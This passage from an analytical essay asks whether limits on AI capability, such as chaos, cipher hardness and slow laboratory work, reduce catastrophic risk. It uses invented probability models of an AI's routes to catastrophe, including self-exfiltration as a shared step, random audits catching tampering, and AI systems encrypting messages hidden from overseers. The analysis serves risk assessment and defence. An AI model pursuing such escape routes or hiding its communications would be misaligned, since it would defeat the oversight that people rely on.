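The pooled estimate is more useful because it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied beginners' success at a typical task by more than about 2.6. This is good evidence against the fear that those models could turn almost anyone into a competent laboratory worker within two months. It can't rule out a smaller benefit, or a larger one over a longer period. The trial also provided the laboratory and treated the tasks separately, so success would not have shown that a beginner could carry out a whole project alone.

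It is also unclear whether the beginners failed for lack of practical skill or because the AI gave them bad advice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests some skills are easier to learn by watching. But beginners also struggled to recognise wrong answers, and those who used AI more did no better at the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having planned the work correctly, but only 12 succeeded, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The later study found that only 29 had used a plan that could work, and 41% of those 29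 succeeded. The others might have succeeded less often even with a correct plan, since the people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work. Even so, wrong advice seems to have caused a good part of the failure. The study also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models, and even weaker evidence about trained scientists. Trained scientists have less to learn from an AI, but they can use more of its advice because they can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the work competently.

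### Later assessments of stronger models

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that internal studies by the UK AI Security Institute found that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from an AI model. The institute also found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. These findings are consistent with the trial, in which some beginners succeeded with AI and some without it. A study can show that beginners succeed with AI, but it needs a comparison group to show that AI made the difference.

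AI developers publish their own assessments, which vary by model. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up experts. When it released the more capable Claude Fable 5 the same month, Anthropic wrote that the biology research abilities of models in that class posed a substantial risk of uplift. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that prevent the general-use version from performing certain biology tasks.

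Such assessments cover newer models than any published laboratory trial, and developers can test their models without safeguards. But the assessments are largely judgements about how test results would carry over to real work, and the 2025 trial showed how hard that is to predict.

None of this evidence sets a limit on what an AI could do without relying on a beginner. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models working alone often did better than the people using them, so the people were not getting the most out of the models. A superintelligence that directed skilled staff or reliable robots would not depend on a beginner's manual skill or judgement, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

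## How evidence of ceilings should change estimates of risk

How much a limit on one capability reduces the total risk depends on the limit and on what else the AI could do. For example, an AI that has to wait weeks for cells to grow can break into computers in the meantime.

### Four questions to ask of any ceiling

Four questions help in judging how much protection a ceiling offers:

- How far above human level is it?
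- How firm is it?
- Does causing harm require the limited capability?
- Does it limit defenders too?

A ceiling far above human level offers people little protection. Chess has a ceiling, but an engine can still be hundreds of rating points stronger than the world champion. A ceiling just above human level offers more protection, but it is still limited. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, argues that superintelligent machines may be at most slightly better than people at predicting and planning, but concedes that a machine that could predict the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading. It also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60% to 70% of games. Small advantages like these matter most when they compound over many rounds.

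How firm a limit is depends partly on the kind of evidence for it, since a physical law is firmer than a conjecture. But a theorem can be certain and still be irrelevant. François Chollet, in an essay on why an intelligence explosion is impossible, cited the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no method can beat brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and thinks it implies nothing useful about AI. The theorem is about random instances, and structure can make a problem much easier. Finding a name among a million in a randomly ordered phone book takes about half a million looks on average, whatever the method, but only about 20 if the book is alphabetical. Most problems that people care about have some structure of this kind, which a cleverer method can use.

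The hardest question is often whether the harm requires the limited capability, because answering it means thinking of every other way to cause the same harm. For example, a thief who has the password doesn't need to break the cipher. The harm may also require much less of the capability than the ceiling allows. A burglar, for example, has to know that the owners are away this week but doesn't have to predict where they will be next month.

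Many ceilings limit both attackers and defenders. If nobody can break a 256-bit cipher, an AI can't read a bank's encrypted files, but its overseers can't read messages that AI systems encrypt and send to each other. Slow laboratory work delays a vaccine as well as a pathogen.

Unpredictability can favour the defender. Suppose an AI has tampered with one of 20 sets of records, and an inspector thoroughly checks one set a day, chosen at random. The chance of catching the tampering is 5% a day, or about 79% over 30 days. A more intelligent AI could not improve its odds by guessing which set comes next, as long as it couldn't see or influence the random choice. But it might be better at hiding the tampering from a thorough check.

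### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose an AI has four independent routes to causing a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the total risk is about 34%.

Suppose researchers discover a ceiling that makes one route impossible. The chance that the other three all fail is 0.9³, or about 73%, so total risk falls to about 27%. Closing a route with a 10% chance of success removes only about 7 points of risk, because sometimes another route would have succeeded anyway.

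Suppose instead that all four routes stay open but share one more step that the 10% did not include, such as copying the AI to computers outside its owners' control. If this step succeeds one time in five, the total risk is 0.2 × 34%, or about 7%. A ceiling that halved the step's chance of success would halve the total risk, and one that made the step impossible would reduce the risk from all four routes to zero.

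The step has this effect only because all the routes share it. If each route had its own obstacle, with the same one-in-five chance of getting past it, the total would be nearly as low, at about 8%. But a ceiling that halved the chance of getting past one obstacle would only reduce the total to about 7%.

A ceiling therefore matters most when it limits something that every route needs. Many plans seem to require avoiding detection and getting enough computing power, but few seem to require breaking one particular cipher. A shared step may also have workarounds. If there were two independent ways to complete it, each with a one-in-five chance of working, the step would succeed 36% of the time and the total risk would rise from 7% to 12%.

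### Linked routes and shifting effort

Real routes are unlikely to be independent. An AI capable enough to succeed by one route is more likely to be capable enough for the others, and careless supervision would make all of them easier. The next table keeps each route's chance at 10% and changes only how the routes are related.

| Relationship between the four routes | Total risk | Total risk with one route closed |
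|---|---|---|
| No two can both succeed | 40% | 30% |
| Independent | 34.4% | 27.1% |
| All depend on one step with a 20% chance, already counted in the 10% | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| All succeed or all fail | 10% | 10% |

When the routes are more closely linked, the total risk is lower, but closing one of them reduces it less. In the third row, an AI that completes the shared step has a 50% chance of success by each route, so closing one of the four only slightly lowers its overall chance of success.

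The table assumes that the AI tries no harder on the remaining routes after one closes. A capable system would probably move its effort to them. Suppose it has four units of effort, and each unit has an independent 10% chance of success on whichever route it is spent. The total risk is then 34% however the AI divides the units among the four routes, so closing even three of them would not reduce it. Extra effort on one route usually brings diminishing returns, so the total risk after closing one route would probably be between 27% and 34%.

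An AI that expected only one attempt would choose the route most likely to succeed. If that route had a 10% chance of success and the next best had 9%, a ceiling that ruled out the first would reduce the risk by just one percentage point.

Switching routes does not avoid a ceiling on a step that all the routes share. This is another reason to look for ceilings on shared steps, and to be sceptical of claims that a limit on one route greatly reduces the total risk.

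### The case that extra intelligence soon stops helping

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the entire future from them. Heninger and Johnson give this idea as one reason people expect a superintelligence to excel at everything. If the world is that predictable, a clever enough system should be able to exploit its regularities in any field.

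Anderson in 2010 and Lawrence in 2016 argued that the world is so unpredictable that, past a certain point, being more intelligent brings only a limited benefit. Sotala summarises their argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* The further ahead a planner looks, the more possible futures there are, and evaluating them takes exponentially more resources. Errors in the planner's model also accumulate over time. Lawrence, quoted in the paper's 2016 draft, compares intelligence to precision in machining, which can improve a great deal but can never become infinite. He writes that beyond some time horizon, more computing power doesn't help "because uncertainty dominates".

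*Limits of the Technological Singularity* supports this argument with a test on a simple chaotic formula. A millionfold gain in measurement precision extended useful forecasts only from 49 steps to 74, a small return like the one in the pinball example.

Another test ran the chess engine Stockfish on 100 positions from the middle of games. For each one, the engine chose moves after searches of different sizes, and the paper compared these choices with the best three moves from a four-hour search of 17 billion positions. Stockfish was no more likely to choose one of those three moves after searching a billion positions than after searching eight million.

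This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be only slightly better than people at getting what it wants, because small gains can still decide who wins. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling of the search still changed the chosen move about 5% of the time. If most of those changes were improvements, then by the paper's estimate, a player that searched twice as many positions as its opponent would win 60% to 70% of games.

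### The case that ceilings leave plenty of room

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Human intelligence has been limited by constraints such as the width of the birth canal, the energy a brain uses and the speed of signals between neurons, so it would be a coincidence if the limit on useful intelligence were also at the human level.

Critics of the argument from chaos add that people have kept finding new regularities to exploit in a chaotic world. Anyone who argues that few regularities remain would have to explain why a superintelligence could not find more, while allowing for the large amount of progress that most of us expect from human science.

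Evidence from forecasting also counts against the idea that looking further ahead always takes exponentially more work. Sotala notes that the superforecasters identified in Philip Tetlock's tournaments predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the limit, but superforecasters may be much closer to it. Their accuracy also falls towards chance for events three to five years away, and AI has so far matched them without clearly surpassing them.

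How predictable a field is depends partly on who is trying to predict it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuition only where stable clues indicate what will happen and feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory they could use to identify the right clues. An AI might find usable clues in fields that seem unpredictable to people. Kahneman and Klein also observed that skill helps even in some very uncertain fields, including poker and warfare. A good poker player can't predict the next card, but will usually win money from a bad player over a long evening.

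Sotala agrees with the critics that no AI could make a single plan covering every possibility, but it might not need one. Experts at most games can't work out a winning strategy from the first move, but they beat novices by responding better as the game develops. An AI could likewise revise its plans constantly and react faster than its human opponents. For example, superforecasters could not have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once they had happened, superforecasters could predict whether the United States would threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban would give in.

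This seems to me the better argument for planning, though it establishes less than a forecast would. The 2016 draft called it plausible that AI would become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The revised paper concludes only that AI might develop significant abilities in a relatively brief time, and that nobody can rule this out.

### Planning for a system that is not all-powerful

Michael Wulfsohn writes in *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018) that after reading about superintelligence, he became preoccupied with the sudden arrival of a machine with complete power over humanity, even though he would have put its probability well below 50% if asked. Other possibilities felt less real to him, such as people keeping control of the machine, or AI progressing slowly from human level to something much stronger.

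Wulfsohn still considers the scenario a real possibility that people should prepare for, and has no evidence that it has led AI safety researchers to make bad decisions. He worries that a vivid scenario influences which problems people work on, even when their stated probabilities are reasonable. Heninger and Johnson agree that the scenario probably takes up too much of people's thinking, regardless of how one judges the evidence from chaos.

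Evidence of ceilings matters because most precautions are useless against an all-powerful AI. Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk from 20% to 10% if an AI has significant limits, and would do nothing if it has none. Someone who assumes the AI has no limits will see no point in the safeguard, but someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of such limits will expect it to cut the risk by 7 percentage points, which is a lot. Evidence of ceilings can therefore make precautions more worthwhile even when it barely changes the total risk.

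### Three mistaken inferences

A system can be dangerous without being all-powerful. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* considers it unlikely that machines will outsmart and manipulate people, since they will be only modestly better at planning, but its own examples from trading and chess show that a modest advantage can matter a great deal. Its better argument is that people could use other machines, without goals of their own, to counter a dangerous one. Sotala also expects specialised AI systems that could detect and respond to a more general one. This defence depends on how good the defenders' tools are, and a ceiling on capability does not guarantee that those tools will reach it too.

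A capability can have a ceiling that nobody has discovered yet, so it is a mistake to assume that a capability is unlimited because no ceiling is known. In 1800 engineers knew of no limit on the efficiency of a steam engine, but in 1824 the physicist Sadi Carnot showed that there is one, which depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. An engine that takes in heat at 450 kelvins and releases it at 300 can turn at most a third of that heat into work, however good its design. Many AI capabilities may also have undiscovered ceilings, because the known fundamental limits rarely settle whether a specific capability is possible, as Genewein and colleagues caution.

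People also mistake a plateau in today's performance for a ceiling. The chess test compared Stockfish with a longer search by Stockfish, so it could show only that more searching had nearly stopped changing the engine's moves, not how close those moves were to perfect play. According to the same paper, AlphaZero, a program that uses a neural network, had decisively beaten Stockfish in a 1,000-game match.

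The paper nevertheless expects neural networks to level off too, partly because adding layers eventually stops helping. Its evidence includes a study of ResNet, an image-recognition network. But ResNet is best known for a design change that let much deeper networks keep improving, so the earlier plateau had come from the previous design.

A plateau is still some evidence of a ceiling. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a task has a ceiling near today's performance. Suppose also that a ceiling would certainly produce a plateau, and that if there were no ceiling, the ordinary limits of the method would produce one half the time. Seeing a plateau should then raise the estimate from 20% to 33%. If a new method with independent weaknesses reached the same plateau, the estimate should rise to 50%. Another hundred tests of the old method would add very little evidence.

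### What a delay is worth

A rate limit makes a harmful project take longer, which gives people more time to notice it and respond. How much this helps depends on whether anyone is looking and how fast they can act.

Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each month of detecting a project and can stop it as soon as they detect it. A two-month project goes undetected 81% of the time, and a two-year project only 8% of the time. If defenders instead need six months to stop a project, detecting it in its last six months is too late.

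| Length of project | Chance of success if nobody is looking | With detection and an immediate response | With detection and a six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| 12 months | 100% | 28% | 53% |
| 24 months | 100% | 8% | 15% |

These figures are also invented, and they assume that the project always succeeds unless someone stops it. The first column of results shows that a delay has no value by itself. The others show that responding six months sooner helps as much as a six-month delay, since defenders who act immediately do as well against a one-year project as defenders who start six months later do against an 18-month project.

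Slow steps in an attack also help defenders less when the response depends on similarly slow steps. If making a pathogen and developing a treatment both take a year of laboratory work, and defenders can't start until they have seen the pathogen, the attackers' delay gives them no head start on the treatment. They can still use that year to look for the attackers' project, and to build factories and stockpile equipment that would be useful against many pathogens.

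An AI might also avoid the slow steps. Sotala argues that recorded material can provide much of the feedback an AI needs, in reply to critics who say it would have to learn slowly because it can gain knowledge only by interacting with the world. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in published grandmaster games, and then checking their answers, than playing matches. An AI could similarly test its predictions of human behaviour against the enormous amount of conversation already online. Learning physics would probably require new experiments, but learning mathematics and software security mostly would not, and an AI could begin with whatever it could learn fastest.

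The reply is less convincing for persuasion than for mathematics, because old conversations don't show how people would have responded to something nobody has tried. Still, a delay in biology gives no extra time to prepare for an attack on computers. A delay in a step that every route shares would help much more.

People also have to prepare during the delay, before they know whether they will need to. A delay makes an organisation safer if it replaces a weak cipher in that time, but not if it postpones the work because the threat seems distant. A delay can even make things worse if people come to believe they are safe, or if the AI uses the time to prepare unnoticed.

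### Discounting a conjectured bound

A *conjectured bound* should reduce an estimate of risk by less than a proven one, because it might fail. The simplest method is to estimate the risk in both cases and weight each by its probability. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if a cipher holds and a 20% chance if it fails. Someone who is 95% confident in the cipher should put the risk at

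0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

About half of this risk comes from the 5% chance that the cipher fails, and an estimate that treated the conjecture as certain would leave that half out. An estimate that ignored the conjecture would be ten times too high.

Risk estimates should use the chance of a usable attack, which may be much lower than the chance that a hardness conjecture is false. OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs in October 2026 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, but OpenAI's algorithm is no better than brute force on any formula that a computer could store. If a conjecture has a 20% chance of being false, and one such failure in ten would lead to a usable attack, the chance of an attack is 2%.

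Estimating these chances is difficult. Laplace devised a rule that gives a rough starting point. If n attempts have all failed and nothing else is known, the chance that the next m attempts will also fail is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If each year of human research counts as one attempt, a conjecture that has stood for 27 years has about a 3% chance of being disproved in the next year. If AI systems fit 27 years' worth of that research into the year, the chance rises to 49%.

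The second figure is probably too high for most conjectures, because the rule gives no weight to the possibility that a conjecture is true and so can never be refuted. It also ignores any other reasons for believing the conjecture. The rule still shows why the amount of serious effort matters more than the number of years, and why a long record of human failure to refute a conjecture becomes less reassuring as AI takes over more of the research.

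Risk estimates need particular care when many systems depend on the same conjecture for protection. If ten targets rely on the same cipher, and it has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all ten become vulnerable is also 5%. If each target instead had its own protection with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing would be less than one in a trillion. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but losing all ten at once is a realistic risk only with the shared cipher.
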